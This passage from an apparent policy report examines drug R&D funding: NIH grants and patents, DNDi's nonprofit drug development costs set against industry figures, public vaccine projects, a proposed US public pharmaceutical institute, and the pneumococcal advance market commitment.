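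Studies that start from approved drugs find that most have a link to some NIH grant, but they also miss the grants that led to no drug. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) followed NIH grants forward and found that 43% had produced a paper cited in some patent. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% had produced a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug.

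### Natural experiments with research grants

Finding more patents in fields with more grant money doesn't prove that grants cause inventions, because the NIH may favor fields where companies were about to make progress anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by using a quirk in how the agency awards grants.

About 180 panels, each covering a scientific topic such as cell signaling, score and rank their own applications. Separate institutes, mostly organized by disease, then fund the applications assigned to them in rank order until their money runs out. Suppose cell-signaling researchers send equally good applications to the cancer institute and the heart institute. If the cancer institute's applications from other panels rank poorly that year, more of its cell-signaling projects will make the cutoff. Research on cell signaling in cancer then gets extra money for reasons unrelated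 to its promise.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2018) uses about 153,000 grants awarded from 1980 to 2005 to compare fields whose applications near the cutoff had similar scores but which received different windfalls. A windfall in one year did not predict more funding in the years around it, as one would expect if it was luck. An extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, compared with 2.3 in the 2015 working paper. Both are net figures that include patents in related research that did not cite NIH work. If public money had simply replaced company research, the total would not have risen.

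About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This makes it hard to judge a disease program by results for that disease alone, and is a reason not to steer basic research too closely toward particular diseases.

The evidence is much weaker for drugs than for patents. Fewer than 1% of the companies' patents covered an approved drug, and an extra $10 million in grants produced about 0.034 of these patents. Since each drug has about eight such patents by the economists' broad count, one more drug would take roughly $2.4 billion in grants. When they counted whole drugs, or only the first patent on each, the estimates based on windfalls were too imprecise to rule out zero effect. They roughly estimate that each dollar of grants returns $1.40 in drug sales. This figure doesn't subtract what companies spent on development, and it leaves out research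 that improved health without leading to a patent.

Studies that compare diseases, without the benefit of windfalls, suggest that the effect fades by phase 3. One study that Sampat reviews found that more NIH money for a disease led to more drugs entering phase 1 trials, but found no reliable increase in phase 3. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that companies pay for nearly all late trials.

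During the Second World War, the US Committee on Medical Research funded work on urgent military problems and, unlike the later NIH, managed it closely from basic science through trials to manufacturing. According to Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started* (2025), the committee began with two ways of making penicillin, chemical synthesis and growing the mold in bulk, without knowing which would succeed. Manufacturers ended up mass-producing it by growing the mold.

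Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, used the committee's research contracts to identify the fields it had supported and tracked them after the war. The committee had mixed results during the war, but afterward these fields grew rapidly, especially in new subjects. This is weaker evidence of cause than the windfalls provide, because officials chose the fields for their military importance and some might have grown anyway. The NIH also took over 46 of the committee's contracts, so continued funding may explain part of the growth.

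### Who gets the return

Cleary and colleagues argue that because the NIH and industry invest similar amounts, the public and companies should get similar returns. But most of the $187 billion went to basic research, which gives the government no rights over the drugs that follow. The government's march-in rights apply only to drugs directly linked to public funding. Enzalutamide is one of the few, so campaigners could ask the government to use these rights to challenge its high US price.

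The dispute over such patents began before the drug was developed. During the war, most of the government's research contracts let companies keep their patents, because officials wanted companies to take part. Critics led by Senator Harley Kilgore called this a giveaway. The medical committee, however, usually kept the rights for the government. It could do so because public agencies were also paying for much of the development and testing.

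The NIH kept a similar policy after the war, but by the 1960s reports warned that it discouraged companies from developing university discoveries. In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own their inventions and license them exclusively. Congress considered making companies repay profits above a certain level and putting a time limit on exclusive licenses, but it left both out and kept march-in rights. *Whose Drugs Are These?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the system with getting publicly funded research to market, including more than 200 treatments that began in federally funded laboratories, but says it fails to make drugs affordable.

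Critics of enzalutamide's price say that taxpayers pay twice, first for the research and then for the drug. They add that the public paid during the early stages, when failure was most likely. Physicians and researchers at Harvard complained in *Fairer Returns on Public Investments* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that the NIH had refused to use its legal powers over the drug.

Defenders of the present system reply that a patent is worth little to patients until someone pays for trials. Medivation and Astellas might not have paid for enzalutamide's phase 3 trial if the government could later hand the invention to a competitor. Sampat accepts part of this argument. By his estimate, public bodies hold a key patent on about 20% of important drugs, and even for those drugs the private contribution may be large. He thinks the useful question is how much exclusivity a company needs before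 it will take on the remaining work. The tracing studies can't answer that, because they measure what each side spent, not the smallest reward companies would have accepted.

March-in rights would therefore do little to lower drug prices in general, even if the government began to use them, though they could matter for an individual drug like enzalutamide. A different law lets the government make or use any patented product if it pays the owner reasonable compensation, but the government has not used that law for prescription drugs for decades.

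Funders can also set terms in advance, so that a company can decide whether the deal is worthwhile before it invests. In 2023 the US government gave Regeneron a $326 million contract for a COVID-19 antibody, on condition that the US list price would be no higher than in other major countries. Another proposal is for a public agency to take shares in the companies it funds. The Harvard critics point out that this would bring money to the Treasury but would not directly help a family that can't afford the drug.

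### The proposed cuts

ITIF, a think tank that favors more funding, writes in *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* that the administration's 2026 budget would have cut NIH funding from roughly $48 billion to about $27 billion. Fierce Biotech reported in September 2025 that Congress, which controls the budget, had shown no desire to make the cut.

By then the administration was already canceling grants. According to ITIF, it had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 by May 2025, worth about $9.5 billion. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration cut or froze just over $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation during 2025. The two organizations must have counted differently, since the smaller total covers a longer period and an additional agency.

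*Federal Investment in Medical Research Delivers Substantial Economic Returns* (2025), from the advocacy group ACT for NIH, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate for a smaller cut. If the NIH permanently spent 10% less on preclinical research outside its own laboratories, about 4.5% fewer new drugs would reach the market, or roughly two fewer a year. At the NIH's 2020 level of spending, this would save at most $3.4 billion a year, or $1.7 billion per lost drug, which is in the same range as the $2.4 billion implied by the study of windfalls.

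Multiplying the estimate by four for a 40% cut would be a mistake. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that his earlier work on patents concerned "small changes at the margin". The analysis in *Science* also assumes that the NIH would drop its lowest-scoring grants first. The NIH's director has instead threatened to end research that does not fit the agency's new priorities, and that research could include projects the panels rated highly. Azoulay expects the effects of cuts on new drugs to begin after roughly 15 years and then accelerate.

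## Costs and output of nonprofit and state drug developers

Often no company is willing to turn grant-funded discoveries into medicines for diseases of the poor. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, almost always kills untreated patients. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The manufacturer of a less dangerous drug had stopped making it in 1995 for lack of profit (Anderson, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, 2026).

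Doctors from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), who had been giving patients melarsoprol, pushed for a drug developer that did not need to make a profit. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) opened in 2003, with MSF, the Institut Pasteur and public research bodies from poorer countries among its founders. It is one of about a dozen product development partnerships founded around that time. DNDi publishes what it spends on each project, which gives researchers a rare chance to check whether nonprofit drug development is cheaper.

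### How a product development partnership works

A DNDi project starts with a target product profile, a written specification of what the product must do. For sleeping sickness, DNDi wanted a pill that health workers could give in remote villages, without the infusions and painful spinal taps that older treatments required.

DNDi then looks for a compound that might meet the specification. Drug companies let it search their chemical libraries, which contain many molecules they dropped because the likely sales were too small. Ren (2019) reports in *Non-Profit R&D Can Successfully Bring New Treatments For Neglected Diseases To Market* that DNDi had screened four million compounds. Partner laboratories improve the best candidates. DNDi raises the money and runs the trials with national health programs, and a company usually handles manufacturing and registration. According to its annual report,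 *Innovation is Hope* (2026), DNDi works with 212 institutions in 47 countries. Those institutions have 2.5 people working on DNDi projects for every member of DNDi's own staff.

The partners settle the terms of access before development begins. The hepatitis C drug ravidasvir came from the US company Presidio, which let DNDi develop it for that disease without restrictions. The Egyptian manufacturer Pharco promised an affordable price. DNDi tested ravidasvir together with an existing drug in Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia approved the combination in 2021 at $300 to $500 for a 12-week course. Hepatitis C treatments had cost nearly $100,000 in some countries.

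DNDi prefers to share its research openly, but it has found that a drug without a patent can be hard to develop. During the COVID-19 pandemic it joined the Moonshot, a project in which chemists around the world submitted more than 18,000 designs for antiviral molecules and published every result without patents. Manufacturers and funders then declined to invest, because a competitor could have patented a small change to a molecule and taken control of it. So DNDi and its partners patented the leading compound. The patent claims only enough to stop anyone else from monopolizing the compound, which DNDi and its partners plan to license to several manufacturers.

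### What DNDi spends on a treatment

DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* lists the nonprofit's direct spending on eight projects, seven of which led to registered treatments. Each cost between €4 million and €60 million up to registration. New combinations and new uses of existing drugs cost the least because some can start as late as phase 3, while a new chemical entity (an entirely new compound) has to go through every stage.

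Those figures leave out projects that failed. After adjusting for average attrition at each stage, DNDi estimates that a new combination or repurposed drug costs €4 million to €32 million and a new chemical entity €60 million to €190 million. In DNDi's earlier estimates, published in 2014, the adjustment more than tripled the cost of a new chemical entity, from €30–40 million to €100–150 million, but only roughly doubled the cost of an improved treatment.

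The attrition adjustment is a calculation, and eight projects are too few to test it well, but DNDi's total spending provides a rough check. DNDi delivered six treatments in its first ten years for less than €183 million, according to the Access Campaign of MSF, one of DNDi's founders. That is about €30 million per treatment, including failures and early work on 12 new compounds. This fits DNDi's estimate for improved treatments but is weak evidence about the cost of new chemical entities, because DNDi had not yet delivered one.

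### Reconciling the estimates with industry's

*Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the best-known industry figure, an average cost of $2.6 billion per new drug, based on confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs. At 2019 exchange rates, DNDi's range for a new chemical entity is about $67 million to $213 million, so the industry figure is at least 12 times as high. *Keeping the Promise* (2023), a publication in support of product development partnerships, cites this contrast as evidence that the partnerships consistently develop drugs more cheaply than companies do. DNDi's own experts told Ren that the numbers were not directly comparable.

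The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The full, capitalized cost of a drug is

capitalized cost = sum over all stages of (C / p) × (1 + r)^t

where C is what one project spends on a stage, p is the chance that a project entering that stage will win approval, r is the yearly return that investors could have earned elsewhere, and t is the number of years from the spending to approval. Dividing by p adds the cost of failures. If a phase 3 trial costs $20 million and 60% of drugs that enter phase 3 win approval, each approved drug has to cover $33 million of phase 3 spending.

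The last part of the formula adds the cost of waiting. Suppose a company spends $100 million over ten years, in payments of $10 million at the end of each year, and investors expect a return of 10.5% a year, the rate that DiMasi and colleagues use. The first payment grows for nine years to $24.6 million, the last stays at $10 million, and all ten add up to about $163 million.

DNDi's estimates include failures but not the cost of waiting. Excluding that cost lowers the estimate by DiMasi and colleagues from $2,558 million to $1,395 million and makes the comparison fairer. Waiting still has a cost for DNDi because its donors, though they expect no return, could have spent the money on something else. At a rate of 3%, which might suit a government better, the same $100 million over ten years becomes $115 million.

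DNDi also receives in-kind contributions from companies, such as staff time and materials, which have averaged 12.5% of its total spending. Its cost estimates exclude these contributions, as well as what companies once spent on building their chemical libraries. The true share of in-kind contributions is probably higher because, according to the accounts in DNDi's *Innovation is Hope*, DNDi records only the help that partners agree to declare and auditors can check, and it ignores discounts. In 2025, in-kind help and partners' own funding for joint projects came to €16.3 million, compared with DNDi's spending of €52.9 million.

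More recent estimates for industry are also lower. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) found an average capitalized cost of $1.3 billion and a median of about $1 billion. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024) put the average at $173 million for a successful drug alone, $516 million including failures, and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital. Including failures about triples the cost in both this estimate and DNDi's, so different assumed failure rates probably explain little of the gap.

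The type of disease explains much more. Infections usually respond to treatment quickly, and doctors can often measure a cure directly, so trials can be short and small. The main trial of acoziborole, DNDi's newest drug for sleeping sickness, had 208 patients and no comparison group, while the phase 3 trial of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide had 1,199 patients. Sertkaya and colleagues found that drugs against infections cost the least to develop, at $379 million including the costs of failures and waiting, or 43% of the average. If the same proportion holds before adding the cost of waiting, an infection drug costs industry about $222 million.

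| Adjustment, each added to the ones above | Industry, per approved drug | DNDi, per new chemical entity |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | $2,558 million | $67–213 million |
| Remove the cost of waiting from industry's figure | $1,395 million | $67–213 million |
| Add 12.5% to DNDi's figure for in-kind help | $1,395 million | $76–239 million |
| Use the industry estimate of Sertkaya and colleagues | $516 million | $76–239 million |
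| Count only drugs against infections | about $222 million | $76–239 million |

After these adjustments, the remaining gap is between a factor of three and nothing. The calculation is rough because it mixes prices from different years, and the 43% is an average for all infection drugs, most of which treat more common diseases than DNDi's drugs do. DNDi's figures also leave out studies after registration and the cost of getting a drug to patients (DNDi, 2019), while those of Sertkaya and colleagues include studies after approval.

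The evidence therefore shows that a public funder can get a new drug for a neglected infection for less than $2.6 billion if companies contribute their compounds and expertise. It doesn't establish that a nonprofit could develop a cancer or heart drug for a tenth of what a company spends.

### Output, speed and failure

By June 2026 DNDi had delivered 14 treatments. Ten are new combinations, formulations or regimens of existing drugs, such as a child-sized dose of a medicine for Chagas disease. The other four rely on three newer compounds: ravidasvir, acoziborole, and fexinidazole, which counts twice because it treats two forms of sleeping sickness. In 2019 DNDi had eight treatments and expected to add seven or eight by 2023, but by early 2025 it had added five.

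Product development partnerships have together delivered more than 79 medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests since 2010, by DNDi's count. This total does not show how many of these products companies would have developed anyway. For sleeping sickness, the number is probably zero, because companies had abandoned even a working drug for the disease.

In 2009, six years after it opened, DNDi delivered its first improvement for sleeping sickness, a combination of two existing drugs. The treatment was much safer than melarsoprol, but patients still needed infusions in a hospital. DNDi had identified fexinidazole as a possible oral treatment in 2005. Clinical trials began in 2009, and the European Medicines Agency gave a favorable opinion in 2018. *Oral fexinidazole for late-stage African Trypanosoma brucei gambiense trypanosomiasis* (Mesu et al., 2018) reports that fexinidazole succeeded in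 91% of patients in the main trial, compared with 98% for the older combination. However, fexinidazole did not require infusions.

Acoziborole requires only three tablets, taken in a single dose. It began in 2009 as a promising molecule in the library of the US company Anacor. DNDi's partners improved it, and DNDi later developed it with the French company Sanofi. Trial results in 2022 showed success rates of up to 96% after 18 months, according to Swiss TPH's *Milestone towards eliminating sleeping sickness* (2026). The European Medicines Agency issued a favorable opinion in February 2026, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved the drug that June for patients aged 12 or over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. Sanofi will donate it. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported in November that 150 health workers from 50 clinics and hospitals in two Congolese provinces had trained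 to use it.

Acoziborole took 17 years from the first molecule to approval and fexinidazole took 13. Fexinidazole spent about nine of those years in trials and review, compared with an average of about eight for the company drugs that DiMasi and colleagues studied. These cases provide no evidence that nonprofits work faster. However, drugs for sleeping sickness are hard to develop because the few remaining patients live in remote places. The Democratic Republic of the Congo reported only 330 cases in 2024, according to DNDi, and that was more than half of Africa's total. Screening campaigns and earlier drugs had already reduced cases across the continent from nearly 40,000 in 1998. Acoziborole, which is meant to help find and cure the last patients, did not contribute to that decline.

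Slow development would add to an investor's costs. At a required return of 10.5% a year, $100 million spent evenly over 17 years would count as about $250 million. A nonprofit doesn't have to pay that return, but patients still wait longer for treatment when development is slow.

*Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2020) found that companies won approval for 39.6% of their vaccine projects and 16.3% of their other anti-infective projects, while sponsors outside industry won approval for 6.8% and 8.2%, respectively. This gap doesn't prove that nonprofits are worse at developing drugs, because the non-industry group includes universities, which run many exploratory trials and may hand their best candidates to companies before approval. Nonprofits may also choose harder diseases. Still, the comparison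 suggests that a public developer should not base its budget on companies' success rates.

The tuberculosis vaccine MVA85A shows how much a partnership can lose on one candidate. Scientists at the University of Oxford designed the vaccine, and Aeras, a tuberculosis vaccine partnership, sponsored a large trial of it in South Africa. *Safety and efficacy of MVA85A* (Tameris et al., 2013) reports that the trial enrolled 2,797 infants. Tuberculosis developed in 32 infants given the vaccine and 39 given a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. By then, more than ten years had passed since the first tests in people. A trial must be large when only a small share of participants will develop the disease, so most of the money is spent before anyone learns that a candidate has failed. DNDi's trials of sleeping sickness drugs were cheap, but every participant already had the disease, so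 those trials are a poor guide to the cost of such vaccines.

### MenAfriVac and Brazil's dengue vaccine

MenAfriVac is a vaccine against group A meningitis, which used to cause huge epidemics across a belt of Africa south of the Sahara. In 2001 the World Health Organization and the nonprofit PATH started a project to develop it with $70 million from the Gates Foundation. African health officials said their countries could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose.

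Large Western manufacturers were not interested at that price, so the project bought one main ingredient from a Dutch company, obtained a method for joining the ingredients from FDA scientists, and had the Serum Institute of India make the vaccine. Burkina Faso began the first national campaign in December 2010 at a price below 50 cents a dose. More than 300 million people have since received MenAfriVac, and countries in the region have reported no group A cases since 2017.

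The vaccine's specification included a price from the beginning, and that price determined who would make it. A funder that waits until a product exists has less choice, because it has to bargain with whoever owns the product. But the scientific risk was low for a new vaccine, since similar vaccines against other types of meningitis already worked, and the project's main task was to make a known kind of product cheaply.

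Brazil's dengue vaccine took longer to develop. The Butantan Institute, a research center and vaccine maker owned by the state of São Paulo, made it from weakened viruses that NIH scientists had engineered. Its phase 3 trial began in 2016 and enrolled more than 16,000 people. *Live, Attenuated, Tetravalent Butantan–Dengue Vaccine in Children and Adults* (Kallás et al., 2024) reported that a single dose prevented about 80% of dengue cases over two years. Brazil's regulator approved the vaccine in November 2025 for people aged 12 to 59.

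Almost ten years passed between the start of the final trial and approval. One difficulty was that two of dengue's four types did not circulate at the trial sites during those two years, so the trial could not measure protection against them. More funding would not have changed which types were circulating. Butantan's work shows that a state body can take a vaccine through a very large trial and register it, which DNDi's smaller projects do not show.

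Other state developers have mostly filled narrow gaps. Brown cites California's public health department, which developed a treatment for botulism in infants and distributed it at cost, and the US Department of Defense, which helped develop vaccines that soldiers needed. These selected successes show that governments can develop medicines, but not how many such projects failed.

### Dependence on a few funders

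A developer that gives its products away or sells them at cost cannot support itself through sales, so it depends on funders. Patton (2025), in *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*, reports that research funding for neglected diseases fell from $4.7 billion in 2018 to $3.7 billion in 2023. Impact Global Health, which tracks this spending, gives a higher 2023 total of $4.17 billion in *Smart Decisions* (2025), nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Patton attributes the lower figures to Impact Global Health as well, so the two totals probably cover different sets of diseases or funders.

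In 2017 Edwards reported in *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* that dependence on two donors put neglected disease research at risk. Governments provided 63% of the funding in 2023, their lowest share on record, mainly because of US cuts. Philanthropies, mainly the Gates Foundation, gave $929 million and made up for most of the decline. According to Anderson, the foundation cut its grants to product development partnerships by nearly a quarter in 2024. The United Kingdom raised its contribution by 55% that year, from $40 million, but is now reducing its overall aid budget.

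DNDi limits each donor to a quarter of its contributions to protect itself if one leaves, but the limit doesn't help if many cut back at once. Its income fell from €57.1 million in 2024 to €48.5 million in 2025, and it reduced spending on research and access by 23%. At a meeting in Berlin in October 2026, the German research official Veronika von Messling called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but said that funders could no longer promise to keep every good one going.

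The conditions on funding matter as well as the amount. In 2025 about 57% of DNDi's income was restricted to purposes chosen by donors. Thi Hanh Cao, its head of fundraising, told Patton that projects sometimes have to wait for their own grants, which makes it harder to develop several compounds in parallel. Donors had also required 65 reports in a single year. A developer with these restrictions can't easily fund several candidates that might fail for different reasons, or move money quickly from a failing project to a promising one.

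One alternative is to reward developers for success. The FDA gives some developers of drugs for neglected diseases a voucher that they can sell or use to get faster review of another product. Sanofi received one for fexinidazole and gave DNDi €39 million as its share, with the last installment arriving in February 2025. DNDi used some of the money to start work on dengue, which donors were not yet ready to fund. But Sanofi received the voucher only after the FDA approved fexinidazole, so donors still had to pay for the research and trials.

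### The proposed National Pharmaceutical Institute

Brown's proposal for a US National Pharmaceutical Institute would extend public development well beyond neglected diseases. The institute would be part of the NIH, and its own scientists would take drugs and medical devices from research through trials to FDA approval. It would choose projects by medical need and sell most of its drugs at or slightly above cost. Existing manufacturers could make the drugs under contract.

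The institute would get first refusal on promising discoveries from publicly funded research, and companies could take those it turned down. The institute would patent its inventions, let public and nonprofit bodies use them for free, and offer companies nonexclusive licenses with fair-pricing terms. Brown regards these patents as a precaution that the institute might eventually drop. The Moonshot's difficulty in finding investors is a reason to keep the patents.

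Brown argues that such an institute could work on antibiotics and other drugs that companies neglect, and also compete in profitable fields such as cancer, where it would push prices down. Its published costs and trial data would give the government better information for negotiating with companies.

There is only weak evidence that a public institute would develop drugs more cheaply. Brown compares a cost of at most $516 million at the NIH with $2.8 billion in industry, but cautions that the figures are only illustrative. The $516 million is an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues for drug development in the United States generally, so both figures reflect largely private development rather than what the NIH would spend. The two estimates were also made in different ways, and the $2.8 billion includes the cost of waiting and of studies after approval, which the $516 million partly omits.

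The size of Brown's proposed institute is another problem. Its budget would roughly equal what the NIH gives to outside researchers, nearly $40 billion a year, which is more than 600 times what DNDi spends. At $516 million per drug, that would pay for about 75 new drugs a year, many more than the whole industry now brings to market. Either the institute could not use so much money well, or its drugs would cost far more than Brown expects. The institute would also need a great deal of experience that the NIH lacks, since companies pay for nearly all late-stage trials.

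A third difficulty is deciding when to stop developing a drug. Brown praises the freedom of the NIH's own scientists, who generally have guaranteed funding for four years at a time and may lose their projects after two bad reviews in a row. This arrangement suits basic research, where a surprising result can justify years of patience, but in drug development it could keep a failing candidate funded for eight years. The institute could, however, adopt stricter rules for trials.

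Companies might also invest less in any field where a public competitor sold drugs at cost, because they would expect less revenue there. This could offset the increase in companies' own early research that Brown expects once they can no longer take over the best public discoveries. The threat of public competition could affect many more drugs than the right of first refusal itself, which would directly affect only the small share whose important patents have NIH support.

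Finally, the institute would need steady funding for longer than most governments last. A new treatment takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and the administration has already proposed deep cuts to the NIH. Brown suggests raising additional money through a tax on drug advertising, but a later Congress could repeal the tax.

There is better evidence for a smaller institute that works only on antibiotics and neglected infections. DNDi and Butantan have brought such products to approval, and a public developer would displace little private investment in markets that companies avoid. However, this institute would not lower the price of a cancer drug like enzalutamide, and that price is one of the main reasons Brown wants a public institute.

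## Evaluations of two international vaccine purchasing schemes

Two large international schemes promised to buy vaccines from companies rather than develop them. One began in 2009 and bought a vaccine against pneumococcus, and the other, COVAX, supplied COVID-19 vaccines until the end of 2023. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, had a central role in both. Both used the name "advance market commitment", although the COVID-19 version mostly worked differently.

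### How the pneumococcal contracts worked

In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward a pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but its makers had designed it for the strains common in rich countries. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer each had a vaccine covering more strains in late-stage trials.

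The scheme opened in 2009. The World Bank managed the donors' money, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited offers and bought the doses. According to Kremer and colleagues, a company promised a set number of doses a year for ten years and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got a share of the donors' money in proportion to the capacity it promised.

In the first round, in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each secured $225 million, or 15% of the fund, in return for promising 30 million doses a year. The money added $3.50 to the price of each dose until it ran out, after about 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract (21%). Each company therefore received $7 a dose for a little over two years and at most $3.50 after that. Paying the subsidy at the start let the companies recover the cost of new production lines sooner.

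Averaged over all 300 million doses, the subsidy is 75 cents a dose, so the donors' fund paid less than a fifth of what a company could earn from the contract. Countries contributed about 20 cents a dose, and Gavi's regular budget paid most of the rest. According to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the fund had paid $851 million by March 2015, and Gavi had added more than $1.18 billion. The well-known figure of $1.5 billion is therefore much less than the full cost of supplying the vaccine.

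### Whether the commitment sped up vaccination

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the new vaccines, and the companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the young children in Gavi's countries had received all three doses, a higher share than worldwide. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. But these figures measure the benefit of the vaccine, and some of those children would have received it without the commitment.

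To estimate what the commitment added, Kremer and colleagues looked for a vaccine that Gavi had introduced at about the same time without such a commitment. From six candidates, they chose the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Three of the others were older vaccines. Many rich countries did not use a fourth, the yellow fever vaccine, so there was no good worldwide rate for comparison. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) is given to older children, which could explain a slow start.

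One evaluation tracked the ratio of coverage in Gavi's countries to coverage worldwide for the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, starting from the year each came into use. Gavi's countries caught up with the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it by 2018, and the world would have lost more than 12 million years of healthy life.

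The three economists had an interest in the result because they helped to design the scheme. Their comparison treats every difference between the two vaccines as an effect of the commitment. Boston Consulting Group points to some differences that came earlier, including a strong WHO recommendation and a campaign that had made governments aware of pneumococcal disease. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages. The commitment may have eased shortages of pneumococcal vaccine, or the difference may have had other causes. On the other hand, the comparison begins when each vaccine was already available, so it would miss any effect of the commitment on how soon the companies finished development.

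Kremer and colleagues argue that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up vaccination. Their figures allow a rough check. Dividing the $1.5 billion fund by the 12 million healthy years saved gives $125 per healthy year, and the additional doses add about $70. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the gain, the total rises to about $1,320 per healthy year. That is still below $1,638, which is the average income per person in these countries and the WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective program. But the threshold is generous. If the donors could have saved a healthy year for $500 another way, the commitment would need to have caused nearly 30% of the gain to match that. The calculation leaves out any benefits after 2018, which would make the commitment more cost-effective.

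Boston Consulting Group's evaluators, hired by Gavi, also compared how quickly countries introduced different vaccines. In the pneumococcal vaccine's first six years, 53 of Gavi's countries introduced it. Over the same length of time, 19 introduced the rotavirus vaccine and 19 introduced the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. The new pneumococcal vaccines reached poorer countries one year after rich ones, compared with eight years for the Hib and HPV vaccines.

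The commitment did little to advance research. GSK and Pfizer finished their vaccines at about the time they had expected before the scheme existed, and the people who chose pneumococcus had known this was likely. Boston Consulting Group therefore did not consider the scheme a true test of whether a promise to buy vaccines can start early research.

A final independent evaluation, which Gavi has summarized, came to similar conclusions after the scheme closed in 2020. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and used Hib, rotavirus and HPV vaccines as comparisons to estimate what might have happened without the commitment. They found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in the pipeline. Supply grew, especially between 2010 and 2016, because manufacturers became more confident that someone would buy. Countries also adopted the vaccine faster, though the evaluators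 thought demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so common. The clearest technical advance was the development of vials holding several doses, which lowered the cost of each dose and helped expand supply.

### Shortages and the wait for a third supplier

In the first three rounds of contracts, UNICEF ordered less than its forecasts called for so that it would have money left for a third manufacturer, which might bring prices down. GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they otherwise might have, according to Boston Consulting Group. The vaccine then ran short. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) puts the shortfall at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. By its account, 23 countries had to delay their programs, and 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine.

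MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, while the final evaluators criticized Gavi and UNICEF for forecasts that were too high and lost them the manufacturers' trust. Both complaints could be right if the errors came in different years. A fund that rewards promised capacity depends on someone predicting demand well in advance, and mistakes in either direction are harmful.

The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019, even though it had grants from the Gates Foundation as well as the prospect of a subsidy. Its vaccine was technically difficult, and the prospect of sales did not speed up the work. In 2020 it won $75 million, or 5% of the fund, when GSK and Pfizer had already received $1.238 billion, or 82%.

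Competition therefore had little effect on prices during the scheme. GSK and Pfizer cut their prices from $3.50 a dose to $2.90, and the Serum Institute reportedly offered $2. Kremer and colleagues expect most of the benefit from the new supplier to come later, both in Gavi's countries and elsewhere. But holding money back for a new supplier, which contributed to lower prices after 2020, also made the early shortages worse, so more children went without the vaccine in 2013.

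### Whether the donors overpaid

MSF argues that the scheme gave two large companies more profit than they needed to take part. It thinks the donors might have set a lower price without losing the companies if they had had better data on manufacturers' costs and more industry expertise.

The economists reply that the right test is a company's reservation price, the lowest price at which it would agree to take part, rather than its production cost. The reservation price can be well above production cost because the company also has to pay for new capacity and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. That fear is believable, since lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose and the US government was paying $137.

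They also calculate how much risk the donors should have taken to get a price of $2 instead of $3.50. A lower price saves $1.50 a dose, which can pay for other health programs, but it might drive the companies away. The donors should try the lower price only if the chance of losing the companies, f, satisfies

f < 1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

where h is the number of healthy years that a dollar saves in other programs, 0.063 is the number that one dose of the vaccine saves, and $3.55 is the donors' full cost per dose at the lower price. The top of the fraction is the health that the savings would buy elsewhere. The bottom is what the world loses with each dose that nobody supplies, after the donors spend the money on something else.

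If other programs save a healthy year for $1,638, the donors should accept no more than a 1.5% risk of losing the companies. At $500 the limit is 5.4%, and at $150 it is about 25%. The economists' defense of $3.50 is therefore strong only if the donors lacked a very cheap alternative. The calculation also assumes that either all the companies take part or none do. GSK and Pfizer probably had quite different costs, so one might have accepted a lower price while the other refused.

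Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the scheme when the price fell by 60 cents to $2.90. At 160 million doses a year, that difference comes to $96 million a year. The donors therefore probably overpaid, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much, and a vaccine can be good value even at a higher price than necessary.

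By the same reasoning, the economists think the 20 cents that countries had to contribute was too much. India did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. They estimate that a full Indian program would have increased the number of children vaccinated by about half. They calculate that offering free doses would have been worthwhile even with only a 9% chance of bringing India in. During the shortages of 2012 to 2014, however, there would have been no spare doses for India.

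### COVAX and CEPI

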